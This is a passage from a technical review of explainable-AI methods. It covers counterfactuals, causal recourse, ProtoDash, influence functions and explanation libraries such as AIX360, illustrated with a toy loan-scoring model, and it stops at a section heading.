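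*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) derives two scores for each feature from counterfactuals. *Necessity* is how often changing that feature alone reverses the decision. *Sufficiency* is how far keeping the feature fixed prevents a reversal when the other features change. The applicant's high debt has the maximum score on both. Low income has a necessity of zero, and it is not sufficient either, because the applicant could get the loan without earning more.

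*Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens, 2023) starts from a finished counterfactual and divides the change in the model's score among the features that differ. Its CounterShapley method applies Shapley's formula to the original record and the counterfactual, which gives the same values as running SHAP with the counterfactual as the only background record and reversing the signs. For the refused applicant and the counterfactual with low debt, the method assigns all 30 points to debt.

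In one example, a 20-year-old with a salary of $1,200 would get a credit card at age 28 with a salary of $4,000. Salary receives 53.3% of the attribution and age 46.7%. The applicant needs both changes, including the eight-year wait, even though age has the smaller share. Readers can easily misread these percentages as a list of priorities.

### Many answers, some of them impossible

One decision can have many counterfactual explanations. Fernández-Loría and colleagues found 15 for one LendingClub applicant and six for another, even though they allowed only one replacement value per feature. Someone has to choose which to show, and a lender could leave out those that make it look bad. Fernández-Loría and colleagues suggest ranking them by a score that reflects what the reader needs. For the Facebook adverts, the score favoured popular pages, because a reader is more likely to recognise them.

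DiCE's counterfactuals can also be unstable. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) made small changes to the input records and found that DiCE's counterfactuals changed more than those from the paper's own method. Two nearly identical applicants could therefore receive different advice.

Another remedy is to give a range for each feature instead of a single value. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested this with 236 people who estimated house prices with the help of a model. Only the group that saw ranges did significantly better than the group without explanations. Röber and colleagues call this clear evidence that ranges are superior, but the differences between the types of explanation were not significant.

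Some counterfactuals are impossible to carry out. In DiCE's results for the income data, Mothilal and colleagues found that more than a third of the counterfactuals that changed education were infeasible. Most of these added a degree without making the person any older, and others took a degree away. They removed the infeasible ones with a filter that checks each counterfactual against rules supplied by the user, for example that education cannot go down, so it catches only mistakes that someone anticipated.

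For the model that predicts reoffending, one counterfactual changed the defendant's race from African-American to Caucasian. The defendant cannot act on that, but an auditor would want to see it. The search may therefore need to hold race fixed for the defendant and let it vary for the auditor.

### Changes that cause other changes

Most counterfactual methods hold every other feature constant, but in real life changing one feature often changes others. Suppose the refused applicant could pay off the debt only with severance pay from leaving the present job. Debt would then be low, but tenure would be short, and the score would be 60 instead of the predicted 70. These side effects can also help the applicant. If a higher income would enable the applicant to pay off the debt, raising income is enough, and the score becomes 90.

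Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore search for the cheapest set of *actions* instead of the closest record. Their method requires a causal model, a set of equations for how each feature depends on the others, and has three steps:

1. Use the applicant's record to work out the personal circumstances that the equations leave open.
2. Set the features that the applicant would act on to their new values.
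3. Recalculate every feature that depends on them, and check the decision for the resulting record.

This solves the problem if the equations are right. *Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse* (2022) lists the calculation's assumptions, one of which is that no unmeasured factor influences several features at once. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that this assumption can be unrealistic. For example, a lender can't see whether an applicant's health affects both income and debt.

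Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models. Accurate ones are hard to build and to explain to the public, and some uses of counterfactuals do not need them. An applicant checking the file for errors can reasonably treat the features separately, because a mistake in the income column does not alter the debt column. The objection to leaving out causal models is much stronger when the applicant wants to know what to do next.

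### Advice that expires

Paying off a debt can take years, and by then the lender may have retrained its model or moved its cut-off. Wachter and colleagues describe advice based on the current model, and Mothilal and colleagues assume that the model stays the same. With low debt, the refused applicant would score 70, which is 5 points above the cut-off. If the lender raised the cut-off to 75, the applicant would be refused again despite having done everything the counterfactual required.

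One precaution is to require a safety margin. DiCE's hinge loss already includes a small one, since the loss reaches zero only when the model gives the desired outcome a probability of about 73%, not 50%. A margin makes the advice harder to follow, because to reach 75 the applicant needs a high income as well as low debt. Developers can also retrain the model on different samples of the data and keep only counterfactuals that work for every version, but this does not protect against a change of policy. A lender could instead promise to honour its advice until a stated date.

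### Measuring effort instead of distance

DiCE counts any change to a categorical feature as 1, so earning a doctorate counts as no bigger a change than switching to a new type of employment. Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that degrees are harder to change, and leave it to users to supply weights. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) tested whether such distances match people's preferences. In a pilot, 20 people recruited on Mechanical Turk each looked at 20 refused loan applications and, for each one, chose between two sets of changes that would have secured the loan.

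Participants preferred the closer counterfactual in 63.81% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. This is not a measure of how well proximity works in general, because the researchers included only pairs in which plain distance and a distance with their own weights favoured different options. The weighted distance matched people's choices in only about 36% of cases. Participants also disagreed in their rankings of the five features, with one putting credit score second and another putting it last.

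Choudhury and colleagues interviewed 41 people twice. They used 25 choices from the first interview to estimate how hard each person found it to change each feature. In the second, participants preferred the counterfactual that suited these estimates 80.2% of the time. Participants also had limits on what they would accept, and one would not consider any option that needed a credit score above 780 because reaching it would take years of on-time payments.

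A model predicted 27 of 32 choices by first discarding options beyond a person's limits and then picking the remaining one that was least burdensome for that person. Choudhury and colleagues warn that they built and tested it on the same data, so it may do less well with new people. The loans were also imaginary, and saying that a change is acceptable is easier than making it.

### What the user has to supply

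A counterfactual library cannot learn people's limits and costs from the model, because the model contains only the effect of each feature on its output. Before a search for the refused applicant, someone has to specify:

- **The target:** a score of at least 65, or more if the advice should survive a change of cut-off.
- **Fixed features:** those the applicant cannot change, such as age in a real loan file.
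- **Ranges and directions:** for instance, that tenure can grow by one year per year and that education cannot fall.
- **Costs:** how hard each change is for this person.
- **Links:** which changes bring others with them.

The lender can supply the target, but in most cases only the applicant knows how hard each feature is to change and how far it can change. Using a form to ask the applicant a few questions before the search would therefore help more than improving the default distance. Strict settings can also rule out every counterfactual. If the refused applicant cannot reduce the debt, for example, none exists, because high income and long tenure together reach only 60.

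## ProtoDash, nearest neighbours and influence functions: explanation by example

A lender can show an applicant past cases even when no counterfactual exists, because the cases are already on file. A nearest-neighbour search finds similar cases, prototype methods find typical ones, and influence methods find influential training records. The three approaches pick out different people in the loan example.

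### The refused applicant's neighbours

A search for neighbours needs a distance. The simplest one for the loan data counts the features in which two records differ. The nearest cases are then the 8% of past applicants with exactly the same record, who all scored 40. They show that the lender treats identical applicants alike, but they give no reason for the refusal. The next nearest differ in one feature:

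| Difference from the applicant | Score | Decision | Share of past applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| high income | 60 | refuse | 32% |
| low debt | 70 | approve | 2% |
| short tenure | 30 | refuse | 8% |

The first two rows show, as querying the model directly does, that low debt alone would have been enough but a high income would not. The neighbour with short tenure is less useful, because readers would already expect the lender to refuse someone with a weaker record. If the lender also discloses the scores, the reader can work out effects of 20, 30 and 10 points, the same as in LIME's explanation.

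The reader still has to guess how the features combine. Assuming that a better value never hurts settles the decision for every kind of applicant except those with low debt and short tenure. The lender could approve all of them, refuse all of them or, as it actually does, approve only those with a high income. A reader who concludes that applicants with low debt always get the loan would be wrong about one in ten of them. Knowing the scores does not remove the uncertainty, because the version of the model with a 20-point bonus for high income and low debt gives the applicant and all three neighbours the same scores as the original.

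A real search might also return a less helpful set. If the software drew three people at random from those who differ in one feature, the set would include an approval only 14% of the time. Scaling the features can also change which neighbour is nearest. Many programs divide each difference by the feature's standard deviation so that a feature with large numbers does not dominate. Tenure varies most among these applicants, so the neighbour with short tenure would then be the nearest.

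### Similar to the eye or to the model

Comparing raw inputs works badly for images, since two photographs of the same dog can differ in nearly every pixel. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) describes an alternative from 1999 that compares the trained model's representations of the cases. Each hidden layer of a neural network turns the input into a list of numbers, and the method finds training cases with similar lists. *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021) compared the layers of image classifiers and found that neighbours found using the last layer agreed best with the network's predictions.

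Cases that are close in this sense may not look alike to a person. The loan model's nearest equivalent to a last layer is its score. An applicant with high income, high debt and long tenure scores 60, and so does one with low income, low debt and short tenure, so the two are identical by that measure even though they differ on every feature.

Even a neighbour that looks similar may be too complex to interpret when records have many features, as *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) notes. The reader has to guess which similarities and differences between two long records matter. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) also points out that checking whether a case really is the nearest one requires access to the whole set of cases. A refused applicant would therefore have to trust the lender's selection.

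### ProtoDash: a weighted summary of a group

Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017) describe ProtoDash, an algorithm that chooses a few real records, called prototypes, to represent a larger set and gives each a weight. The weights cannot be negative, so that people can read them as the importance of each prototype. IBM includes ProtoDash in its AI Explainability 360 toolkit.

The algorithm relies on a kernel *k*, which here is a function that measures how similar two records are. It looks for prototypes *z* and weights *w* that minimise the discrepancy between the prototypes and the *n* records *x* in the group:

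$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j)\;-\;\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}w_j\,k(x_i,z_j)\;+\;\sum_{i,j}w_i w_j\,k(z_i,z_j),\qquad w_j\ge 0$$

The first term does not depend on the choice of prototypes. The second rewards prototypes that resemble many records in the group, and the third penalises prototypes that resemble each other. Trying every possible set would take too long, so ProtoDash adds one prototype at a time:

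1. Calculate each candidate's average similarity to the group.
2. Subtract the part of this similarity that the prototypes chosen so far already account for.
3. Add the candidate with the highest remaining value.
4. Recalculate all the weights, and repeat from step 2 until there are enough prototypes.

Gurumoorthy and colleagues prove that ProtoDash's result is within a factor of the best possible one, though that factor depends on the kernel and the data.

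Suppose the lender wants two prototypes of its approved applicants. The similarity between two records is 1 if they are identical and halves with each feature that differs. ProtoDash first picks an applicant with high income, low debt and long tenure, and then one who differs only in having short tenure. Their weights are 0.50 and 0.44. A third prototype would have low income, low debt and long tenure, with a weight of 0.11.

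Someone who sees only the first two will probably conclude that the lender requires both a high income and low debt. But prototypes only show who gets loans, and most of those people have high incomes partly because most applicants do. Gurumoorthy and colleagues call the cases that the prototypes represent worst "criticisms", and suggest showing these too. Here that would be the approved applicant with a low income, who is the most relevant case for the person the lender refused.

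ProtoDash can also choose records from one set to represent another. If it must represent only the refused applicant and can choose only from approved applicants, it picks the neighbour with low debt and gives the others a weight of zero. In this case, it works much like a nearest-neighbour search.

In both uses, the algorithm never runs the lender's model. The model affects the prototypes only through its decisions, which determine who is in the approved group, so any model that made the same decisions would have the same prototypes.

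### Influence functions: tracing a prediction to its training data

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, start from a counterfactual about the training data: how would this prediction change if a certain record had been missing? The direct way to find out is to delete the record, retrain the model and compare. Doing this for every record is usually far too slow, so they adapted a technique from statistics that estimates the effect without retraining:

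$$\mathcal{I}(z,z_{\text{test}})=-\,\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Here *z* is a training record, *z*<sub>test</sub> is the case to explain, θ̂ stands for the trained model's parameters and *L* is the loss, or error. The influence 𝓘 is the effect on the loss for *z*<sub>test</sub> of giving *z* slightly more weight in training. The gradient on the right measures how the loss for *z* changes with the parameters. *H*, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how quickly that loss rises as the parameters move away from θ̂. Together they determine how the parameters change when *z* gets more weight, and the gradient on the left converts that change into a change in the loss for *z*<sub>test</sub>. Deleting *z* from a training set of *n* records therefore changes the loss for *z*<sub>test</sub>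 by about −𝓘/*n*.

The refused applicant has no known outcome and therefore no loss, but the same calculation works for the score. Suppose the lender fitted its model by linear regression to 1,000 earlier loans with the same mix of borrowers, and that one borrower did 50 points better than the model predicts. The effect of that record on the applicant's score depends on who the borrower was:

| Borrower's differences from the applicant | Effect on the applicant's score |
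|---|---|
| none | +0.31 |
| low debt | +0.25 |
| short tenure | +0.21 |
| low debt, short tenure | +0.15 |
| high income | +0.06 |
| high income, low debt | 0.00 |
| high income, short tenure | −0.04 |
| high income, low debt, short tenure | −0.10 |

Borrowers with low incomes have the most influence because the model has few other records from which to learn how to score them. A low-income borrower who differs from the applicant in two features therefore has more influence than a high-income borrower who differs in one. A record whose outcome the model predicted exactly would have no influence, even if it were identical to the applicant's. Influence methods thus tend to find records that are rare or poorly predicted, rather than those most similar to the applicant's.

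Koh and Liang found a similar gap between influence and resemblance in photographs. They trained two classifiers to tell dogs from fish. One was a support vector machine that compared pixels, and a training image had less influence on its prediction the less it resembled the image being classified. The other used a large neural network, and some of the training images that most helped it identify a fish were pictures of dogs.

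Their clearest practical example is about finding faults in training data. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital, after removing 20 of the 24 children. Three of the remaining four had been readmitted, and the model then made wrong predictions for many other children. For one of these errors, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The model's coefficients did not reveal the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child. The researchers had planted the fault themselves and used a simple model, but the test shows how a developer could use the method. It is less clear how a refused applicant could use a list of the people in the training data who most influenced the decision.

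### Cost and fragility

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so a network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid building it by approximating the product of the inverse Hessian and the test case's gradient. They need to do this only once per test case, and then combine the result with the gradient of each training record.

Boosted trees need a different method because their output is stepwise. In *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) propose BoostIn, which adapts an earlier method that adds up gradients from across training. For squared error, as *AXIL* (2023) explains, the earlier method multiplies the errors of two records wherever a tree puts them in the same leaf, then adds up the products over all the trees. On 22 data sets, BoostIn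 performed at least as well as existing methods and was about 10,000 times faster.

The influence-function formula assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. Linear and logistic regression can meet this condition, but deep networks generally do not. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual effects in a network that had not finished training, but the network had only about 2,600 parameters.

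Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested the method more widely. They began with networks small enough to calculate the Hessian exactly, and compared the method's ranking of influential records with the ranking from retraining. The rank correlation was 0.97 for a network trained with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper networks also did worse. The results also depended on the choice of test case. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, re-examined these experiments because they thought the cause of the fragility was still unclear.

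Retraining is also an imperfect standard. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, note that the effect of deleting one record depends heavily on randomness in training, and that deleting a single record can miss the effect of a group. If the training data include a hundred near-identical borrowers, deleting any one of them barely changes the prediction, although together they may determine it.

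### Influence in large language models

Language models have far more parameters and training examples, so researchers simplify the Hessian further. *dattri-LLM* (2026) is one of several recent software libraries for this work. But a fast calculation does not guarantee that the right examples are ranked highest.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested this by training pairs of small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model in each pair was trained on the full text, and the other on the same text without the sentences containing a certain grammatical pattern or fact. When only the first model answered a question correctly, most of the influential sentences should be among those withheld from the second.

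For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential examples contained the pattern. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, while BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, scored 100%. Some of the apparent misses were still relevant, since a sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" might well help a model learn how reflexives work.

Results were weaker for facts, where at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. In the models trained on Wikipedia, two thirds of the top ten contained only one of the two names. This part of the test is less decisive because the models must have learned many of the facts from other text. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by only about three percentage points. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Ruis and colleagues on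 models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents that supported a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the examples. Checking the estimates takes a lot of compute. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, retraining to validate the attributions took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

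Other methods work in the opposite direction. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, adjust the model towards and away from a text it has generated, and measure which training examples it then predicts better or worse. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever of the many methods supports the claim they want to make about the data. That could matter a great deal if influence scores are ever used to decide who gets paid for training data.

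### Other people's records

A nearest neighbour, a ProtoDash prototype or an influential record is a real person's data, so showing it to an applicant reveals someone else's file. DiCE's search through past records has the same problem, but feature scores and most counterfactuals do not. Removing the names helps, but someone in a small town may still recognise a former colleague from the remaining details.

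In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) studied what an attacker could learn from a service that explains predictions by showing influential training records. When a training record is submitted to such a service, the explanation often includes that same record. An attacker who has someone's details can therefore submit them and see whether the same record comes back, which would reveal that the person was in the training data. If the model was trained on patients with a certain disease, this would also reveal the person's diagnosis.

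Shokri and colleagues also tried to recover whole data sets. Random queries soon stopped revealing new records because a few unusual records influenced most predictions. The team therefore wrote an algorithm that searches for inputs on which the records already recovered have little influence. For data with many features, it recovered almost everything. Members of minorities were at particular risk because unusual records tend to have more influence. In the loan example, the rare low-income borrowers are likewise both the most informative cases for the applicant and the most exposed.

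### Comparables: adjusting an example step by step

Readers also tend to rely on very few examples. In interviews for *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), some people estimating prices from similar cases used only the closest one or two. A house similar overall may still differ in ways that affect its price, and the example alone does not show how large that effect is.

Estate agents deal with this by adjusting. They take the sale price of a similar house, called a comparable, and add or subtract an amount for each difference from the house they are valuing. Zhang and colleagues use a model's predictions to calculate these amounts:

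1. Start with a few real cases whose outcomes are known.
2. From each, build a path of hypothetical cases that ends at the case to explain, preferably changing one feature per step.
3. Use the model's predictions along the path to put a value on each step.
4. Add these values to the comparable's real price.
5. Average the adjusted prices, with more weight on the more similar comparables.

The algorithm fits the path as a chain of straight segments. The chain should follow the model's predictions with few changes, no feature changed twice, no reversals of direction and steps of similar size. These aims conflict, so the user has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler path.

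One of their examples starts from a house that sold for $600,000:

| Step | Change in price |
|---|---|
| Living area falls from 1,180 to 910 square feet | −$76,800 |
| Condition improves from 3 to 4 | +$2,800 |
| Distance to downtown falls from 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +$44,800 |

The adjusted price is about $571,000. A second comparable gives $662,000, and the weighted average is $620,000.

The steps make it easier to spot strange behaviour. Being 0.05 miles closer to downtown supposedly adds 16 times as much as being in better condition, which would make most buyers suspicious. Either the model or the path could be wrong, because the path is only an approximation. The model's predictions for these two houses differ by about $50,000, while the three steps add up to a fall of only $29,000. Zhang and colleagues do not prove that the paths are faithful to the model, but in their tests on house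 prices the paths followed it more closely than simpler adjustments did, and people who used them made better estimates.

The order of the steps can matter as well. In the loan model with the bonus, an applicant with everything in their favour scores 110, and it takes two steps to get from there to the refused applicant's 40. If income changes first, it accounts for 40 points of the 70-point drop and debt for 30. If debt changes first, it accounts for 50 and income for 20. SHAP averages over such orders, whereas a path shows only one.

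An appraiser the team interviewed raised a different objection, that the hypothetical houses in between have no market price and so make the estimate less certain. The method also takes the comparables as given, although appraisers said good ones were hard to find. The choice of comparable matters for the refused applicant too. A path from the approved neighbour with low debt has one step, the change the applicant needs. A path from ProtoDash's first prototype has two, and it does not show that the income step is unnecessary.

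## AI Explainability 360 and what other libraries contain

IBM Research released AI Explainability 360 (AIX360) in August 2019 to put many kinds of explanation into one open-source Python library. A lender could otherwise install separate packages to give a refused applicant feature scores, a counterfactual and a similar past case.

In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) justify AI Explainability 360 by arguing that people want different things from an explanation. A doctor checking a diagnosis may want to see similar patients with the same diagnosis. A regulator wants to know how the model behaves as a whole, a developer wants to know where its predictions are uncertain, and someone refused a loan wants to know the main reasons and how to reverse the decision.

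### Three users of one loan model

To help people choose a method, the paper offers a small decision tree of questions, such as whether the explanation should cover one prediction or the whole model. It then applies the tree to three people at an imaginary bank:

| User | What they want | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | to check one recommendation | ProtoDash, to find similar applicants with the same result |
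| Refused applicant | to know what to change | Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) |
| Bank executive | to know whether the model is sensible overall | ProfWeight or Boolean rules |

CEM searches for a minimal set of features that is enough to keep the decision, and for features that must be absent for the decision to hold, which makes it close to a counterfactual method. For the refused applicant in the loan example, high debt is enough for a refusal, and low debt must be absent.

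The Boolean rule method, BRCG, learns a short rule that joins conditions with "and" and "or". Trained on the loan model's decisions, it could return the rule "approve anyone with low debt and either a high income or a long tenure". This rule reproduces all eight decisions in the loan table, and the applicant can see from it why the loan was refused and what would get it approved. Three importance scores cannot express an "and" or an "or". A rule this short would usually only approximate a real model.

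The decision tree puts counterfactuals in the same branch as LIME and SHAP, under local explanations based on features. A data scientist who follows it on the applicant's behalf could therefore end up with SHAP, even though changing SHAP's top feature for the loan score would not change the decision.

### Eight methods, then nineteen

The first version had eight methods, and neither LIME nor SHAP was among them:

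| Method | What it produces |
|---|---|
| BRCG | a short Boolean rule that makes the decision |
| Generalized Linear Rule Models (GLRM) | a weighted sum of rules |
| ProtoDash | a few weighted records that represent a group or a case |
| ProfWeight | new weights for the training data, so that a simple model learns from an accurate neural network |
| Teaching Explanations for Decisions (TED) | a model that gives a decision and an explanation, learned from explanations that people wrote |
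| CEM | what is enough for a decision, and what must be absent |
| CEM-MAF | the same for complex images, using attributes that people can name |
| DIP-VAE | independent high-level features found in images |

GLRM can learn the version of the loan model with a bonus for high income and low debt, since the bonus is a rule with a weight of 20. TED takes more work to use, because somebody has to write explanations for the training cases. A bank might have these if its loan officers recorded their reasons.

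AI Explainability 360 was built to offer alternatives to the default methods, but version 0.2.0 added LIME and SHAP, according to Trusted-AI's *Releases*, the project's list of versions on GitHub. Version 0.3.0 added nine more methods, bringing the total to 19. One of them, Interpretable Model Differencing, finds rules for the cases in which two models disagree. Another searches a set of real records for the closest one with a different outcome. Three are for time series, including a version of LIME.

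The closest-record method needs only the model's outputs, so a lender that buys its scores from another company could use it. That lender could not use CEM, the 2019 paper's choice for the refused applicant, because CEM needs access to the model's internals.

### What IBM reports about its use

In a paper about the library's first two years, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2022), in *AI Explainability 360*, describe a financial institution whose data scientists wanted to answer four questions about each model:

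| Question | Methods in AIX360 |
|---|---|
| Which features matter most in general? | BRCG, GLRM, ProfWeight |
| Which features drove this decision? | LIME, SHAP |
| What is the smallest change that would alter it? | CEM, CEM-MAF |
| Do similar inputs get the same decision? | ProtoDash |

In this scheme, LIME and SHAP address one question in four. This is weak evidence of what companies want, though, because according to the paper, the toolkit itself inspired some of the questions.

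In another case from the paper, a chip manufacturer used ProfWeight to improve a small decision tree by about 13%. Its engineers then tightened control of some of the features the tree relied on, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%. The IT division of a large corporation used CEM to explain why a model had put customers' complaints in the wrong category. Its experts found about 80% of the explanations reasonable, compared with 40% for an earlier approach that resembled LIME. IBM's researchers were reporting on their own software and did not name the companies, and the paper gives too little detail to rule out other causes.

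The best-documented success came in a competition run by FICO, the American credit-scoring company, on applications for home equity credit. IBM's entry used BRCG and consisted of two rules with three conditions each. It was 72% accurate, while the best models of any kind reached about 74%. Geada and colleagues report that the outcomes are split almost evenly, so always guessing the more common one would be 52% accurate. FICO's judges showed data scientists the explanations without the predictions and asked them to work out what the model would predict. Their accuracy counted for 70% of the score and their speed for 30%, and IBM's entry scored highest.

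FICO did not publish the scores, so nobody outside the company knows the margin. The winning entry was a model simple enough to read without post hoc explanation, so the result is evidence for using simple models rather than for buying explanation software.

### Three explanations that need two installations

AIX360 is free for commercial use under the Apache 2.0 licence. It joined the LF AI & Data Foundation, an independent open-source body, as an incubator project in 2020. Its development has since slowed. Version 0.3.0, released on July 31, 2023 according to the package-security service Safety CLI, was still the latest in May 2026.

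The PyPI page for *AI Explainability 360 v0.3.0* lists the Python version each method needs. Most run on Python 3.10, but SHAP, CEM and ProfWeight need Python 3.6, which stopped getting security fixes in December 2021. Methods that need different versions may not work in the same environment. The bank in the 2019 paper would therefore need one installation for the loan officer's ProtoDash and another for the applicant's CEM. LIME and SHAP also need different versions. The page's installation notes are out of date too, since they describe version 0.3.0 as coming to PyPI "soon".

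The 2022 paper announced a version 0.2.2 for the end of 2021, with four more methods based on counterfactuals and influence functions. The release history doesn't list version 0.2.2, and version 0.3.0 has no influence functions.

Far fewer people use AIX360 than LIME. It had been downloaded from PyPI 26,218 times by September 2021. In April 2026, DepScope listed 385 weekly downloads for the *aix360* package, a tiny fraction of the LIME package's figure. DepScope also gave AIX360 0 out of 25 for maintenance, an automated score that fits the release history. A new project should therefore hesitate to depend on AIX360, even though it is the broadest library in this comparison.

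### What the libraries contain

The table lists the methods named in published descriptions of nine libraries. A dash means the description includes no method of that kind. The last column gives the year of the description or, for AIX360, of the release.

| Library | Feature importance | Counterfactual or contrastive | Examples | Rules | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIX360 | LIME, SHAP | CEM, closest record | ProtoDash | BRCG, GLRM, RIPPER | 2023 |
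| Alibi | SHAP | counterfactuals, CEM | – | anchors | 2021 |
| Captum | integrated gradients, LIME | – | – | – | 2025 |
| DALEX | LIME, SHAP | – | – | – | 2021 |
| DiCE | – | counterfactuals | – | – | 2021 |
| InterpretML | LIME, SHAP | – | – | – | 2021 |
| LIME | LIME | – | – | – | 2022 |
| SHAP | SHAP | – | – | – | 2022 |
| TrustyAI | LIME, SHAP | counterfactuals | – | – | 2022 |

Eight of the nine libraries include LIME or SHAP. At least four have a counterfactual or contrastive method, at least two have rules, and at least one has examples. These counts are minimums because short descriptions omit some methods and libraries may have added others since. The rows for 2021 come from *A Systematic Review on Model-agnostic XAI Libraries*, by Darias, Díaz-Agudo and Recio-Garcia. Alibi's rules are called anchors, which are sets of conditions that are nearly always enough for the prediction.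 In the review's example, a model that predicts cervical cancer classed people as healthy with 97% precision if they were 31 or younger and had never had a sexually transmitted disease.

The libraries also differ in what they work on. AIX360 handles tables, text, images and time series, while Captum is for PyTorch neural networks. TrustyAI can also explain decisions made by hand-written business rules, which have no training data. Afful (2025) notes in *ExplainBench* that InterpretML includes explainable boosting machines, a type of boosted model that stays readable.

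IBM's own 2019 comparison covered nine toolkits in six columns, and only AIX360 had a tick in all six. Three of the columns, including "persona-specific explanations", had a tick only for AIX360. The columns follow AIX360's strengths, so the table is a poor measure of how much variety the other toolkits offer. It had no column for counterfactuals or similar cases, so Alibi got a single tick, for local post hoc explanations.

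### Integrated gradients in Captum

Captum's best-known method for neural networks is integrated gradients. Its path from the reference input *r* to the actual input *x* is a straight line, and a feature's score is its average gradient along that line multiplied by how far the feature moved:

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-r_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(r+\alpha(x-r)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the actual input. In practice the software calculates the gradient at points along the line and averages the results.

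In the loan model with the 20-point bonus for high income and low debt, the reference is an applicant with everything in their favour, who scores 110, and the path ends at the refused applicant, who scores 40. Income's gradient starts at 40, which is its own 20 points plus the 20 of the bonus. It falls to 20 as debt gets worse along the path and the bonus fades. The average is 30, so income's score is −30. Debt's gradient falls from 50 to 30, which gives −40, and tenure gets zero because it doesn't change. The scores add up to −70, the difference between the two applicants' totals.

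SHAP gives the same values here if that one applicant is its background data, though the two methods can differ on other models. Integrated gradients takes less computation for large inputs, because one backward pass through a neural network gives the gradients for every pixel. Like SHAP, it depends on the choice of reference. It also runs the model on points between the two inputs, such as an applicant whose income is halfway between low and high, even though the loan data contains no such applicant.

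The method doesn't work for the lender's decision to approve or refuse. That output jumps from 0 to 1 at the cut-off and is flat everywhere else, so the gradient is zero at almost every point. Boosted trees have the same problem, which is one reason lenders with boosted models usually use SHAP instead.

### When two libraries offer the same method

Darias and colleagues did their review for iSee, a European project that aims to help people share and reuse experiences with AI explanations. They trained a random forest and a neural network to predict cervical cancer from 858 records, and explained both models with five libraries.

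The review found that InterpretML, DALEX and AIX360 all run LIME and SHAP through the original authors' code, and that Alibi does so for SHAP. For these methods, the choice of library therefore mostly affects how the user calls the code and how the results look. The review compared the libraries on both, but did not report whether they produced different numbers. It ranked InterpretML first because of its ease of use and interactive dashboard, although InterpretML offers fewer methods than Alibi. Alibi and AIX360 returned some of their contrastive explanations as raw data that a programmer has to convert before anyone else can read it. AIX360's versions of LIME, SHAP and CEM had no advantage over those in other libraries.

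LIME and SHAP spread partly because a library's developers can add either one by writing a thin wrapper around existing code. The library's users may then inherit the original code's default settings along with the method.

The cancer models were poor, which limits what the example can show. Only 6% of the people in the data had cancer, so a model that predicted no cancer for everyone would be 94% accurate. The random forest was 88.8% accurate and identified only 6.2% of the cancer cases. The libraries still produced neat charts for it. DiCE's counterfactuals for one patient reduced the number of years she had smoked, a change she could not make.

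When libraries write their own code for a method, the same name can refer to different calculations. Captum's version of LIME, for example, uses far fewer copies by default. TrustyAI's version differs further, because it multiplies each coefficient by a factor that is smaller when the feature separates the two outcomes poorly. With the settings in Geada and colleagues' paper, this factor lies between 0.30 and 0.86 for a model with three features, and between 0.96 and 1.00 for a model with twenty. In a model with three features, one feature could therefore rank below another whose coefficient is less than half as large.

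TrustyAI also offers several ways of choosing SHAP's background data. Geada and colleagues tried them on a model of Californian house prices. A random sample, a set of cluster centres and the full training data gave very similar SHAP values. When they instead generated background records for which the model predicted the lowest price in the data, nearly all the SHAP values became positive, because almost anything about a house raises its price above that of the cheapest. They recommend this kind of background for non-technical readers because the comparison is easy to describe.

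The two toolkits' developers also disagree about which explanations suit which people. TrustyAI's developers consider LIME well suited to customers because it gives a simple ranking, and SHAP better for auditors. IBM's researchers would give the refused customer a contrastive explanation. Neither paper tested its recommendation on customers.

### Metrics that need a score for every feature

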